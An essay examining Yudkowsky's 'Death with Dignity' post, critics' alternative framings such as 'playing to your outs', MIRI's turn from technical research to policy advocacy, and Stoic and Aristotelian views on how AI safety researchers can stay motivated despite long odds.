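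Another imaginary reader wants to tell everyone that things are fine, to keep people calm and to raise more money for the safety movement by exaggerating how much hope there is. Yudkowsky answered that if good people lie, nobody can learn anything from what good people say, and they can't coordinate even with one another. The lies would do the most damage if an opportunity came and researchers suddenly needed a government to act, because they would first have to explain why they had spent years telling it not to worry. This reason for honesty would be just as good if humanity had a 50% chance of survival.

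Yudkowsky's argument for keeping to ethical rules in general depends on success being unlikely. Someone might be tempted to break a serious rule if that would save the world, but it makes no sense to break one for a plan that will fail anyway. He wrote, "My ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure".

Yudkowsky also thought that people who consider breaking the rules usually overlook most of the consequences. For example, someone asked to rob a bank and give the money to the poor might see only that the poor get money, and conclude from expected utility that they should do it. A person with a feel for consequences would also think, without prompting, of the chance of getting caught, the cost of insuring banks, and what would happen if everybody with a good cause did the same. Yudkowsky told people who don't naturally think of such consequences to stop calculating and rely on their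 ordinary sense of good and bad behaviour.

These arguments are a weaker safeguard against extreme acts than they seem. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't do anything extreme and unethical unless it would really save the world, and that no such act would. His restraint therefore depends on his belief that such acts would fail. If a reader shares his despair but is sure she has found an exception, only his warning that people in her position are nearly always wrong remains to restrain her. He seems to have seen this problem. He described himself as only a "relatively" safe person to be near as the world ends, and when the imaginary reader said that some of his fans didn't seem safe at all, he admitted that he had failed to teach them what he knew.

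These rules are all supposed to follow from a careful expected-utility calculation, but Yudkowsky thought that asking what is dignified gives the same answer faster. A third commenter on Ladish's post explained how that could work. If two plans both leave the chance of survival at about 0%, comparing their risk of death doesn't help, but a person may still be able to tell which plan is more dignified. The commenter compared this to tidying a program when you don't know where the bugs are.

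The post's advice works only if a researcher's sense of dignity responds to the right things. The commenter had in mind acting sanely and caring about the outcome. A researcher who thinks dignity means not making a fuss might never warn anyone, because warnings are embarrassing, and would do badly when measured by humanity's log-odds of survival.

### What was a joke and what was meant

The last imaginary reader asks whether the post is an April Fool's joke. "Why, of course!" Yudkowsky replies, and then calls it a preview of what he might need to say later if matters got that desperate. He had just said he wanted to leave an easy line of retreat for people who might do something unhelpful if they believed him. When the relieved reader asks how to decide which mental world to live in, Yudkowsky answers that they should work out what is true and consider nothing else.

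This left some readers unsure what MIRI had decided. Bensinger answered them in a comment that he first showed to Yudkowsky and to Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, and both endorsed it. He said only the title and the answer to the last question were jokes. The title was absurd because neither a high p(doom) nor a way of motivating oneself is a strategy. But he said Yudkowsky's pessimism was real, and that Yudkowsky found the framing motivating and was sincerely suggesting it to others who shared his outlook. Expressions such as "0%" were not literal, but Yudkowsky's posts usually use such colloquial language. Ladish also thought most of the content was serious, because he had heard Yudkowsky say basically all of it on other days of the year.

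Bensinger then went through what the title might mean for MIRI. He said that a plurality of its research leaders, weighted by their say in decisions, did think humanity's chance of success was very low, and that MIRI would plan accordingly. He didn't think this was very new. In 2014 the *Financial Times* had reported that Soares gave only a 5% chance that people would program sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. Soares became more hopeful for a time after a conference in Puerto Rico, where some important people seemed to understand the problem, but later decided they understood it less well than he had thought.

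MIRI did not require its staff to share the pessimism or to think in terms of dignity, and researchers could choose their own direction without approval from Yudkowsky or Soares. They did not all agree about the odds either, as Bensinger's 2021 survey had shown. Bensinger also denied that MIRI had given up on reducing the risk or would refuse to become more optimistic if the situation improved.

Bensinger guessed that Yudkowsky wrote the post when he did because Yudkowsky and Soares had gradually become gloomier and less confident about which actions would help. He thought they had also come to believe that survival was more likely if people in the field talked more candidly.

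If so, the joke at the end was a mistake. Bensinger made clear in a comment that the post wasn't a preview and that Yudkowsky already believed what it said. The comforting answer was therefore false, even though the post tells people not to comfort others with falsehoods. Most readers could probably tell that the answer wasn't sincere, but one told Bensinger that nobody should be surprised at the confusion. Bensinger later agreed that the post shouldn't have been framed as an April Fool's joke.

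## The objections to the dignity framing, and playing to your outs

Yudkowsky's post drew nearly 500 comments. Many of the critics accepted his forecast, at least for the sake of argument, and objected to the attitude he recommended.

### Whether it demoralises people

The best-known objection came from a LessWrong user called AI_WAIFU, who opened with "Fuck. That. Noise." AI_WAIFU wrote that helping humanity die with dignity felt like giving up, whatever the odds, and that someone who feels that way won't fight as hard. AI_WAIFU added, "I want a catgirl volcano lair not 'dignity'", and argued that a plan that asks reluctant people for effort should offer them something they want.

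One reader answered with the story of a man who makes it his life's work to build a time machine. He loses hope but can't bear to give up, so he keeps making plans that assume time travel is possible. If he tried something less ambitious, he might invent a flying car. This is a good argument against unrealistic plans, but AI_WAIFU was complaining about an unappealing goal, and a person can badly want the lair and still plan realistically. Another reader suggested a simpler remedy, which was to replace "dignity" with "heroism" throughout and change nothing else.

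Some readers were hurt. One had been in tears and asked for mental health guidance, guessing that 10–40% of AI researchers suffer badly from thinking about doom. Another could not switch off the despair and was going drinking. Ladish later mentioned a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered from hearing Yudkowsky say that every plan would fail.

Others reacted in the opposite way. One reader realised that nobody knew what to do and decided to try to solve alignment rather than leave it to the experts. Another had the same experience and "somewhat radically" changed the direction of their life, while a third felt calmer.

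Both reactions happen, but the comments can't show how common either is, because people with mild reactions seldom comment. The post's many upvotes don't show that it motivated anyone, either. When a bewildered reader asked why people had upvoted it, some praised its candour, one put the chance of survival at 30% but wanted people to share their beliefs, and one wished they could give Yudkowsky a hug. Distress is also a poor measure of lost effort, since a person may cry over a post and go back to work the next day.

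Wanting to help is also of little use to new recruits if they don't know where to start. When one reader asked Yudkowsky for advice on entering the field so late, he had none, because he wasn't sure what would still make a difference.

### What the phrase brings to mind

In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish objects to the wording of "dying with dignity". He reports that when he searched for the phrase, the first results were about terminally ill patients choosing to end their lives. In ordinary use it means accepting death instead of fighting it, the opposite of what Yudkowsky wanted.

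Yudkowsky defined what he meant by "dignity", but the definition isn't enough because the framing is meant to change how people feel, and their feelings follow the word's ordinary meaning. Readers of Ladish's post suggested rewording the phrase as "die with honor", "die fighting with dignity" or "Dying with Integrity, Sanity, Courage, and Optimization" (DISCO). One objected that any slogan of the form "dying with X" sounds like somebody who has given up and is going through the motions.

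A few people thought some acceptance was useful. One commenter had needed a period of mourning, in October 2017, but did not want to be in that mood hour by hour while working. Another preferred Yudkowsky's framing because they thought people who have already faced the prospect of death are less likely to panic if a real opportunity appears. That is plausible, but nobody offered evidence for it.

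### Aiming at dignity or aiming to win

In a longer reply, the alignment researcher Alex Turner assumed that humanity was probably doomed and asked which theorem about ideal agents implies that he must therefore be glum. He argued that feelings are not beliefs, and he thinks of some feelings as actions that are hard to control. Someone can believe the odds are terrible and still feel strong and enjoy the work.

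This is right, but Yudkowsky hadn't claimed otherwise. He had offered dignity as a goal to people who were already struggling to stay motivated. Turner's more serious objection is that people's goals affect which plans they look for. Suppose your mother is starving in a locked vault and you don't know how to break in. You could look for dignified plans, which would work if the door had been installed badly, or for a way to get her out. Turner thinks that someone trying to get her out will find better plans, including better dignified ones.

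He supported this with an older Yudkowsky essay about people who only try to try. A person who wants a million dollars and has one dollar left can buy a lottery ticket and say she did her best with what she had. Someone satisfied with having tried will stop at the first plan that counts as trying.

In theory, a useless gesture earns no dignity under Yudkowsky's definition, because it adds nothing to humanity's log-odds of survival. In practice, nobody can measure those gains, so researchers judge their own contributions and can overrate them. This makes Turner's worry reasonable. A commenter pointed out that his own approach has a similar weakness, because a person determined to win can forget how little of the situation she sees. Turner said only that dignity was the wrong aim for people like him.

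He also argued against going home to spend the last ten years with family and friends. Good plans are much the same whether the world is doomed or hopeful, since both cases call for skills, money and trustworthy institutions. He would tell newcomers that they probably won't save the world, but that if they still want to help, they should master deep learning and practise clear thinking. This advice is honest and would be useful after many kinds of lucky break. It also gives newcomers something specific to do, which Yudkowsky's answer did not.

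Other readers objected to the unit of dignity, because average log-odds can fall while the probability of survival rises. A reply in the thread compared the measure to a gambler's rule. Suppose each bet gives a gambler a 51% chance of doubling her stake and a 49% chance of losing it. Staking everything every time maximises her average winnings, but leaves her only about a 0.1% chance of having any money after ten bets. She does better in the long run by staking a small fraction of her money each time, here 2%. Similarly, people who expect many more chances to improve humanity's position should prefer steady gains in log-odds to one big gamble. This is a fair defence of log-odds as a rule of thumb, but it fails when no bets remain.

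### Whether MIRI was giving up

One comment from 2022 has held up especially well. The commenter wrote that if alignment was going to fail, the way out was to stop anyone from building the dangerous systems, and that policy had a better than 50% chance of doing this if people tried it seriously. Sceptics pointed to research that makes viruses more dangerous, which the US government stopped funding for three years and then allowed again. The commenter had little support for the 50% figure, but 21 months after the comment, MIRI made policy and public communication its main work.

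That change is relevant to a harsher accusation, made mainly in comment threads, that talk of dignity was a cover for abandoning MIRI's plans. The bluntest version came in January 2024, when a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum welcomed MIRI's new strategy as better than "a deceptively dignified and misrepresentative resignation to death". The commenter soon apologised for being nasty but left the remark up because more readers had agreed with it than disagreed. Someone else replied that the 2022 post had been needlessly confusing, which is a milder criticism than calling it dishonest.

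The commenter accused MIRI of giving up and of misleading people. The second accusation is hard to sustain. MIRI could hardly have used a joke in 2022 to hide the failure of the research programme it began in 2017, because Soares had publicly written in December 2020, sixteen months before the post, that the programme had "largely failed".

The accusation that MIRI had given up has more support. In 2021 and 2022 it looked for better plans while supporting its old research on a smaller scale. Its yearly spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022. MIRI (2024) revived its newsletter in April 2024, having sent none since July 2022. Together with Yudkowsky's lack of advice for newcomers, these facts suggest that MIRI had lost faith in its main plan and had nothing to replace it.

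MIRI found its next plan after ChatGPT appeared. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for a worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, and for a week his article was the magazine's most visited page. Later that year Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, attended a US Senate forum that Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened by asking the guests for their p(doom). Bourgon announced the new strategy in January 2024, explaining that MIRI had become less hopeful about a technical solution and somewhat more hopeful about politics. He still thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but he knew of no plan that was more likely to.

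MIRI then stated its objective as convincing the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and called this the most viable path. This was a reversal, because in 2021 Yudkowsky had worried that public alarm might hinder the research a miracle would need. One of Bourgon's colleagues dissented in the announcement, arguing that research was what MIRI did best and that MIRI would achieve more by persuading scientists and company leaders than by hoping for regulation within three years.

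The change was also consistent with MIRI's history. Its founders set out in 2000 to build superintelligence as fast as possible because they thought greater intelligence would bring greater morality. They dropped that idea around 2003, and MIRI has since moved from building a community to mathematical theory, then to engineering, then to politics.

After the turn, MIRI was much more active. In the months after Yudkowsky and Soares's book became a bestseller, it held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million (MIRI, 2025). According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), the fundraiser raised only $3.4 million, including a $1.6 million matching grant. But Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, then gave $10 million and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million, which helped roughly triple MIRI's reserves.

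Some MIRI staff are now working out what a halt would require. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty that would stop dangerous advances but let people keep using today's safe systems. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) introduces a daily news service and mentions six new governance papers and an article in *The Hill* calling on the US government to lead a global halt.

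The pessimism is still there. Tech Times UK's *AI Safety Leader Stops 401(k) Contributions Over Fears AI Could Wipe Out* (2026) reports that Soares, now MIRI's president, has paid nothing into his retirement account for ten years.

So MIRI did abandon its plan for its own researchers to help solve alignment in time, though it still supports a little technical research. But it kept its goal, and people who had resigned themselves to death would have had no reason to draft a treaty. The post came out after MIRI had dropped one plan and before it had settled on the next, and the writing reflects that.

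Bourgon credits the public rather than the dignity framing, because the public took the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. This fits Yudkowsky's prediction that any luck would come from a surprising direction and would help those who had kept working. However, the luck Yudkowsky wanted to prepare for in 2021 called for a closed machine-learning project with trusted staff, and what MIRI needed instead was people who could talk to senators.

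### Playing to your outs

Ladish wanted a framing as realistic as Yudkowsky's but more motivating. He found it while discussing the post with two friends, Eli Rose and Seraphina Nix. Rose recalled some advice for players of the card game *Magic: The Gathering* who are probably going to lose. They should work out which cards could still save them, called their "outs", and plan for drawing one. They will be tempted to limit the damage instead, but players who are far enough behind almost always lose that way.

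Suppose a player has 9 life points, her opponent has 6, and whoever reaches zero loses. Her opponent has three creatures that each deal 2 damage every turn. She holds a spell that deals 3 damage, which she can use either to kill a creature or to hurt her opponent. She can cast one spell a turn, and of the 30 cards left in her deck, only a second copy of the spell would help her.

The safe play is to use the spell to kill a creature. She then takes 4 damage a turn instead of 6 and lasts until the third attack instead of the second, but she is certain to lose because she needs both copies of the spell to take away her opponent's 6 points. The risky play is to aim the spell at her opponent, which leaves him with 3 points. His creatures then bring her down to 3 as well, and she draws a card. She has a one in thirty chance of drawing the second copy and winning. Otherwise she loses a turn earlier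 than she would have with the safe play.

Ladish says his strategy is identical to Yudkowsky's and only the mindset differs. "Dying with dignity" makes him picture a peaceful patient, while "playing to your outs" makes him picture a careful, engaged player who knows she will probably lose but keeps looking for a way to win until the game is over. He also wants to keep hope, though Yudkowsky had advised against investing it in survival. Thinking about a glorious future helps Ladish get up in the morning, and he sees no contradiction between doing so and believing the odds are long.

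In the card game, though, the strategies can differ. The player gives up her safety in the 29 cases where the card doesn't come in order to win in the one where it does, whereas Yudkowsky wanted work that would help in as many situations as possible. Ladish avoids the conflict by adding that nobody should bet on one unlikely scheme, and that playing to one's outs may mean spending most of one's time looking for them. He would look for promising alignment research, talented people, or policies that gain time. This addition makes his advice nearly the same as Yudkowsky's, but much less like the card game.

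### Unknown outs and reckless players

A *Magic* player knows what is in her deck, but one commenter warned that people who adopt Ladish's framing do not know all their outs. The commenter thought they should imagine somebody screaming this at them until they fully absorb it. Otherwise, they would play to the outs they can think of and ruin others they never noticed.

Even in a game, a player may have misread the position. If killing the creature gains her an extra turn, and there is a 5% chance that the turn would let her win, she should kill it rather than take the gamble, which wins only 3.3% of the time. Another commenter saw this as a reason to drop the framing, because if the advice comes down to learning more about the state of the game, people might as well say that.

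Ladish replied that finding outs is no harder than adding dignity, since in most worlds where humanity wins, somebody will have found an out and played to it. He admitted that he didn't know of any, but he was working on things that an out might require and hoping that someone would find one. This approach is sensible, but it concedes the critics' point. MIRI's experience also supports the critics, because its leaders had considered and mostly dismissed the opening it found in 2023.

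The framing might also encourage people to assume comfortable improbabilities, since they can call any favourite scheme an out. Ladish acknowledges this risk. He thinks a successful plan will probably need several unlikely things to go right, and that it is legitimate to work on one of them without assuming that the others will happen. If survival requires four things that each have a 20% chance, someone who raises one of them to 40% doubles humanity's chance of survival, however unlikely the other three are. This defence works only if survival depends on the part she is working on. If that part matters in just one of many possible plans, she is still betting on a favourite scheme.

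Ladish's answer about reckless or violent acts is weaker. He says that most such plans are dumb and unlikely to work, for the reasons Yudkowsky gave, and that playing to one's outs does not justify carrying out bad plans. A commenter replied that doing huge damage is much easier than solving the problem, so even if the framing improves most readers' behaviour, the harm done by a few exceptions could outweigh the benefit. Ladish called this a legitimate concern but suggested that people drawn to destructive plans tend to carry them out badly, citing Aum Shinrikyo. That example is not very reassuring, because the cult's 1995 nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands.

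Ladish was frustrated that a post like his needed such warnings, and compared it to having to tell people who stand up to bullies not to murder anyone. But he agreed that Yudkowsky's framing was better for discouraging unethical acts. He thought the bigger problem was that too few people were trying to make good plans. He may be right that too few are, but if one reckless act can undo the work of a hundred people, "playing to your outs" has to inspire more than a hundred people for each one it misleads into acting recklessly.

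One reader could imagine a single company playing to its outs under shared leadership, but expected a hundred people acting separately to get in each other's way. Ladish was very confident that the dignity framing was bad for him, somewhat confident that his own framing would help people like him, and not very confident that it should replace Yudkowsky's in general.

### Different framings for different people

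Bensinger liked both Yudkowsky's post and AI_WAIFU's comment. He thought Yudkowsky was guarding against losing sight of reality, and AI_WAIFU against losing the will to work. He advised people to try several framings and keep whichever worked for them, and he would not have recommended the dignity framing to everyone doing good work.

Letting people choose a framing is harder when they read the same websites. After another reader said that the word "dignity" was upsetting, Bensinger apologised and compared the problem to competing access needs, where one group needs something that another can't tolerate. He suggested that if Yudkowsky and Soares kept using the word, somebody could explain how to make a web browser replace it with something sillier.

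Bensinger's view fits the comments better than the claim that either framing is best for everyone, but the comments can't confirm it. In a proper test, researchers would randomly assign people who already think survival unlikely to read Yudkowsky's case, Ladish's or neither, and then follow them for a year. They would record whether people stayed in the field and how much they worked, and reviewers who didn't know which text each person had read would judge their plans. To find out whether different people need different framings, the researchers would also have to switch each person between the framings several times. Otherwise they couldn't tell lasting differences between people from month-to-month variation.

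Even a good trial would probably miss the danger that worried Ladish's critics most. If one reader in a thousand did something reckless, a trial with 400 people would have about a two-in-three chance of including no such reader.

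## Choosing a goal within your control: Stoic and virtue-based grounds

Dignity points and outs both depend on events outside a researcher's control. She earns dignity only if her work actually raises humanity's odds, and an out helps only if it turns up. She could instead adopt an internal goal, such as doing her best, whose achievement depends only on her conduct. The Stoics, a school founded in Athens around 300 BC, built their ethics on this idea, and within two centuries their critics had found its weak points.

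### What is up to us

Epictetus, a former slave who taught Stoicism in the early second century AD, divided the world into things that are up to us and things that are not. The *Handbook of Epictetus* places our opinions, impulses, desires and aversions in the first group, and our bodies, possessions and reputations in the second. The survival of humanity also belongs in the second group, so anyone whose happiness depends on it is relying on luck.

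The Stoics held that virtue, which they understood as skill in living well, is the only real good and is enough for happiness. They called health, wealth and even life "indifferents", because having them does not make anyone happier in the sense that matters. Some of these, such as health, are *preferred indifferents*, which a sensible person chooses when she can. Klein (2014) explains in *Of Archery and Virtue* that the Stoics thought virtue normally requires people to look after their health. Someone who does so and falls ill anyway is as happy as before. By this reasoning, humanity's survival would also be a preferred indifferent. A researcher should work for it, but she would be no less happy if the work failed.

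The best-known illustration comes from *De Finibus*, where Cicero has the Stoic politician Cato the Younger describe an archer whose ultimate end is to do everything he can to aim straight. If a gust of wind carries the arrow away, he has still achieved that end. Hitting the target is "to be selected but not sought", in the translation used in *The Metaphor of the Stoic Archer, Explained* (Burton, 2022).

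The goal of doing everything one can to hit the target is attractive when the odds are low, because an archer can achieve it as fully with a one-in-a-hundred shot as with an easy one. It also avoids a fault in the dignity measure, since maximising average log-odds can mean rejecting a risky plan that raises the chance of survival. Someone doing everything she can to hit the target would accept that plan. Her internal goal changes how she judges herself afterwards, but not which plan she chooses.

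### Why aim at a target that doesn't matter?

Carneades, who led Plato's Academy in the second century BC, thought the Stoic position was confused. In Klein's reconstruction from Cicero, he argued that every skill serves something outside itself, as medicine serves health and navigation serves a safe voyage. If virtue is the skill of living, it must also serve something outside itself. The Stoics could then either admit that health and the other things virtue pursues are real goods, which makes happiness depend partly on luck, or say that people have two final ends, virtue and those things, which contradicts their claim that there is only one.

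More than two centuries later, the Greek writer Plutarch made the objection humorously. A speaker in his *On Common Conceptions* says that anyone who claimed an archer does all he can in order to do all he can, and not in order to hit the mark, would seem to be talking in riddles. The speaker compares this to saying that people digest their food in order to take a walk, or that nature made health for the sake of hellebore, a plant that doctors used as a drug.

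The same speaker also makes the more serious objection that the Stoic account is circular. Choosing something is rational only if there is a reason to want it. The Stoics say that the goal of life is to choose rationally among things that have value. When he asks what these things are valuable for, the answer is that they are valuable for the goal, which is choosing rationally. This gives no reason to prefer health to sickness.

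If humanity's survival makes no difference to anything that matters, an AI safety researcher could ask why she should do her best at her job rather than at crosswords.

Antipater of Tarsus, who led the Stoic school and argued with Carneades, replied that an archer achieves his end by shooting skilfully, whether or not he hits. He was repeating the Stoic position without explaining why anyone should shoot. Plutarch mentions people who thought that Antipater was hiding behind clever words and that the rest of the school shouldn't be blamed for it.

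The Stoics' better answer was that some activities are worth doing well even if their results are worth nothing. Cicero's Cato compares wisdom to acting and dancing rather than to medicine. Epictetus describes Socrates at his trial as a man playing ball, where the ball was prison, exile, poison and the prospect of leaving his children fatherless. A ball player must try hard to get the ball to the right place, even though nothing good happens when it arrives.

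Klein believes these were the Stoics' own examples and that Carneades introduced the archer to attack them. He reads Cicero's passage, which describes an unusual archer who wants only to aim well, as a reply. This is a minority view, and Sellars, in *Stoicism and the Art of Archery*, follows the more common one and credits the comparison to Antipater.

Games such as golf show that it isn't incoherent to try hard for something worthless. But the comparison fits AI safety poorly because a golfer's target is arbitrary. She would lose nothing if the club moved the hole, whereas researchers did not choose human survival just to have something to aim at.

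AI safety work is much more like medicine, and Aristotle's account of medicine suits it better. He distinguished the function of a skill from its end. The end of medicine is health, but the doctor's function is to promote health as far as possible, so "even those whose recovery is impossible may be properly treated". A doctor can do her job perfectly, lose the patient, and still have every reason to wish the patient had lived.

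According to Klein, a strict Stoic would call that wish irrational. The Stoic doctor does everything she can to cure her patient but doesn't desire the cure, because it is neither up to her nor truly good. If the patient dies, she has nothing to regret. Aristotle's doctor gives up this protection from regret, but she can answer Plutarch, since she treats people because she wants them to get well. That seems a good exchange for a researcher too.

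She would also find it hard to adopt the Stoics' calm without their beliefs about the universe. They thought divine reason arranges everything for the best. The early Stoics even expected the whole world to burn up periodically and then begin again. Someone who believes this can accept the end of the world as part of a good order, but an AI catastrophe would bring no such renewal.

### Internal goals in tennis

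William Irvine, a modern philosopher, offers a version of the internal goal that doesn't require these beliefs. Abdaal's *The Trichotomy of Control* quotes his advice on things people partly control, such as the result of a tennis match. Irvine says a Stoic player will aim to play her best, not to win. He thinks this may even help her win, because a player set on victory can get flustered when she falls behind.

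Sellars finds a similar idea in Eugen Herrigel's 1953 memoir of learning archery in Japan. The harder Herrigel tried to hit the target, the more he failed, and his master told him to stop caring what happened to the arrow. An archer who doesn't care about hitting the target shoots more smoothly and so hits it more often.

This answers Plutarch in a different way. The tennis player wants to win for ordinary reasons, and she adopts the internal goal because it keeps her calm and perhaps improves her play. The internal goal is a framing that needs no theory about what is truly good.

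However, one man's memoir is weak evidence that it works, and research differs from archery. An archer decides where to aim and then releases the arrow in a moment. A research project can take years, and the researcher has to keep asking whether she is working on the right problem. Caring less about the result might steady her in a tense meeting with a government minister, but it could also let her spend years on a method that will never work.

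Irvine also goes too far when he says that the player has complete control over playing to the best of her ability. An injury or a bad night's sleep can spoil her game. Similarly, a researcher may lose her funding or her access to the models she studies. To make the goal fully internal, she has to aim at doing the best she can with whatever she has at the time.

### Sabien's way to be okay

That is almost exactly the goal in Duncan Sabien's *A Way To Be Okay*, the fullest version of this approach in AI safety. When he published the essay in February 2023, Sabien thought it frighteningly likely that he would die before his child's twelfth birthday, and overwhelmingly likely that nothing he tried would prevent it. He still described himself as okay, able to enjoy the present and make plans. From their conversations, he guessed that Soares coped in much the same way.

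Sabien is fairly convinced by a psychological theory that people feel all right only if they have a plan they expect to succeed. Without one, they become depressed, search frantically for another, or deceive themselves about what is coming. If someone's plan includes being alive in thirty years, bad news about AI can make them stop expecting it to succeed. Sabien therefore wanted a plan he could expect to succeed whatever the news.

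Sabien had long given related advice to middle-school students. A child who can't feel better until her parents admit they treated her unfairly has made her "victory conditions" depend on someone else, and if her parents are stubborn, she may wait forever. Many of the students hadn't realised they could choose different ones. Sabien's own victory condition is to have done the best he could throughout, given what he had and where he was.

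Sabien also thinks of himself as a person who does his best rather than as "the guy who fixed everything". The same values led him to teach in a school for three years and later to go into the wilderness with a group of AI researchers, just as the equation y = 2x + 7 stays the same but gives a different y for every x. A researcher who thinks like this can more easily drop a failing project without feeling that she has become somebody else.

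Sabien uses "best" to mean the best that was possible. He warns against "fabricated options", choices that people wrongly believe they had. Someone who blames herself for not working ninety hours a week may be regretting something she could not have done.

Sabien calls his attitude "a sort of Stoic mentality", but on the most important point he disagrees with the Stoics. In the handbook, also known as *The Enchiridion*, Epictetus advises a man who kisses his child to remind himself that the child is mortal, so that he won't be disturbed if it dies. Sabien is very disturbed. He calls the end of the species a large and traumatic tragedy and says that he has grieved over it. He claims only that it can't quite cut at the core of him. (In a postscript he suggests that people should be ready for what Kierkegaard called infinite resignation.)

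Plutarch's objection therefore doesn't apply to Sabien, who tries to save humanity because he wants it to live. In effect he accepts what Carneades said the Stoics would have to accept, that more than one thing matters. This makes his peace of mind less secure than a Stoic's was supposed to be, because much of what he loves still depends on luck.

Sabien's essay describes what works for him, and he says it may not work for everyone. It may be harder for an adult to decide that her family's death won't devastate her than for a child to decide to stop waiting for an apology. His practical argument is more widely useful because it applies even to people who care only about the outcome. He expects that if he made his emotional victory depend on survival, he would behave erratically and might become hopelessly depressed, which would make him worse at preventing the disaster.

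### Courage when the odds are bad

Sabien explains how a person can bear to keep working, but not why she should. One reason comes from virtue ethics, the view that we should act as a person of good character would. Such a person doesn't abandon people in danger just because she will probably fail to save them.

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle observes that professional soldiers are brave while they believe they are stronger than the enemy, but are the first to run when they are outnumbered, while citizen soldiers stay at their posts and die. He doesn't consider even the citizens fully brave, because they stay partly from fear of disgrace, whereas a truly brave person stands firm because it is noble. He also denies that optimists are brave if their confidence comes from past victories, because they run away when things go badly. A researcher who joined the field because she expected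 to win may, like the professional soldiers, be among the first to leave when the forecasts get worse.

Aristotle thinks brave people can be pained by what they lose. He says the thought of death pains a good man more than others, because his life is especially worth living, and that this makes him no less brave and perhaps more so. Sabien's grief fits this view much better than it fits Epictetus's.

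But Aristotle also limits courage to situations where people can put up a fight or where it is noble to die, and he says someone drowning at sea can do neither. If an AI catastrophe is like a shipwreck, with nothing left for anyone to do, a researcher who goes on writing papers isn't being courageous. The argument from virtue therefore depends on the work having some real chance of helping, so it can't replace an estimate of what the work achieves. The philosopher Lawrence Becker gives a related rule in *A New Stoicism* (1998), that people should not directly attempt the impossible, so good form doesn't excuse an archer who shoots at the moon.

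A good person sometimes stops, just as a good doctor stops operating on a patient whom surgery can't save and treats the pain instead. If the whole field of AI safety could do almost nothing for humanity's chance of survival, a good person might leave to become a nurse. That wouldn't be cowardly, though leaving useful work because it had become frightening would be. When the work is worth doing, courage mainly keeps her steady, so that she doesn't have to reconsider her career every time somebody publishes a gloomier forecast.

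### Caring about one's own record

A researcher who expects everyone to die and takes comfort in having done her best may seem to be worrying about the wrong person.

The philosopher Bernard Williams examined this accusation in his 1976 essay *Utilitarianism and Moral Self-Indulgence*. Utilitarians make it against people who refuse to do something distasteful that would have better results, and who seem to put their own moral purity ahead of other people's welfare. Williams traced the fault to a misplaced concern with oneself, in which a person cares less about others than about being someone who cares about them.

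Williams was mostly defending people against the charge of self-indulgence, which he thought critics made too readily. A generous man helps because he sees that somebody needs help, and he doesn't need to think about how generous it would be. Similarly, a researcher could turn down a job at a company that builds dangerous systems, even though she might reduce the risk from inside, because she is thinking about the people those systems may harm. She is self-indulgent only if she is mainly thinking about how the job would look on her record.

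Sabien's framing invites the accusation because his victory condition is about himself. Whether the accusation is fair depends on when a person uses that condition. If a nurse whose patient has died tells herself at the end of her shift that she did everything she could, only a harsh critic would object. The accusation would be fairer if she had spent the shift thinking about how well she was doing. A researcher can likewise think about survival when choosing what to do, and consider her own conduct later, when deciding whether to blame herself.

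We can test her motives with cases where a good record and a good result conflict. Suppose she discovers that another team's method is better than hers, and that she would help most by cleaning up their data, dull work that will earn her no credit. If she cares about the outcome, she will do it. Or suppose she could choose between a world where she worked heroically and everybody died, and a world where she wasted her career and other people saved everyone. She should choose the second without hesitating. Sabien presumably would, since he says he badly wants to live and that a world without the catastrophe would be better.

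A strict Stoic would have trouble with this choice because, if virtue is the only good, she would be giving up the only thing of real value for billions of preferred indifferents. Many people will conclude that the strict Stoic view is wrong, however comforting it is.

### Checking whether you really did your best

An internal goal depends only on the person who holds it, so she is usually also the one who judges whether she has met it. A researcher can spend a year on a pleasant problem that helps nobody and sincerely tell herself that she did her best. The idea of fabricated options makes this easier, since she can call any harder path impossible. Sabien recognises the danger and says that many people need the opposite lesson, because they blame circumstances for what they could have changed. A commenter on Gretta Duleba's *Another Way To Be Okay*, written in parallel with Sabien's essay,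 similarly warned against becoming so accepting that one never acts.

Cicero's archer has to do everything he can to aim straight, which includes looking at where his arrows land. If they all go to the left and he never adjusts, he isn't doing his best, however sincerely he tries.

An archer can learn little about his skill from a single shot. Celso Vieira, a reader of Sellars's article, pointed out that a good archer may miss because of bad luck and a poor one may hit by accident, but that over ten more shots the good archer might hit eight times and the poor one not at all.

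Surviving superintelligence isn't something anyone can attempt repeatedly, but a researcher can try for many nearer targets. She might test whether her monitoring method catches deceptive behaviour that colleagues have deliberately trained into a model, or see whether other teams adopt her tools. Suppose researchers who are doing their best hit targets like these 30% of the time, and those who are fooling themselves hit them 10% of the time. One miss is weak evidence of self-deception, because the first group misses 70% of the time and the second 90%. Ten misses in a row are much stronger evidence, because they happen to the first group only 2.8% of the time and to the second 35%, which makes them about 12 times as likely among researchers who are fooling themselves.

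The targets must be easy enough to hit fairly often. If the two rates were 5% and 1%, as they might be for whole research projects, ten misses would favour self-deception by only 1.5 to 1, and a career would end before the evidence was clear.

She should also choose her targets before she starts, or she may end up choosing them to fit her results. She can write down which results would make her change her method or leave the project, and ask a colleague who doubts her approach to judge the results she gets. The colleague should also judge whether the targets matter, because it is easy to score well on tests that have nothing to do with survival.

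These results are evidence of how well she is aiming, but they shouldn't become her new goal. If she can't feel all right until she has hit eight targets out of ten, her peace of mind depends on luck again. Still, if she misses all ten, she has to find out why. She has nothing to reproach herself for if the cause was bad luck or targets that were too hard. But if the cause is her method and she keeps using it, she can no longer say that she is doing her best.

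## Whether the work can matter if nobody survives

A researcher may do her best and still leave nothing behind. People usually hope that good work will last. A bridge stays up after its engineer dies, and a teacher's pupils go on to teach others. Trisel (2004) reports the philosopher Ernest Partridge's claim that people have a "basic need" to care about a future beyond their own lifetimes, because they identify with places, causes and communities that they hope will outlast them. Extinction would frustrate that need completely, and nobody would be left to read the tombstone on which Yudkowsky wanted humanity's efforts to look better.

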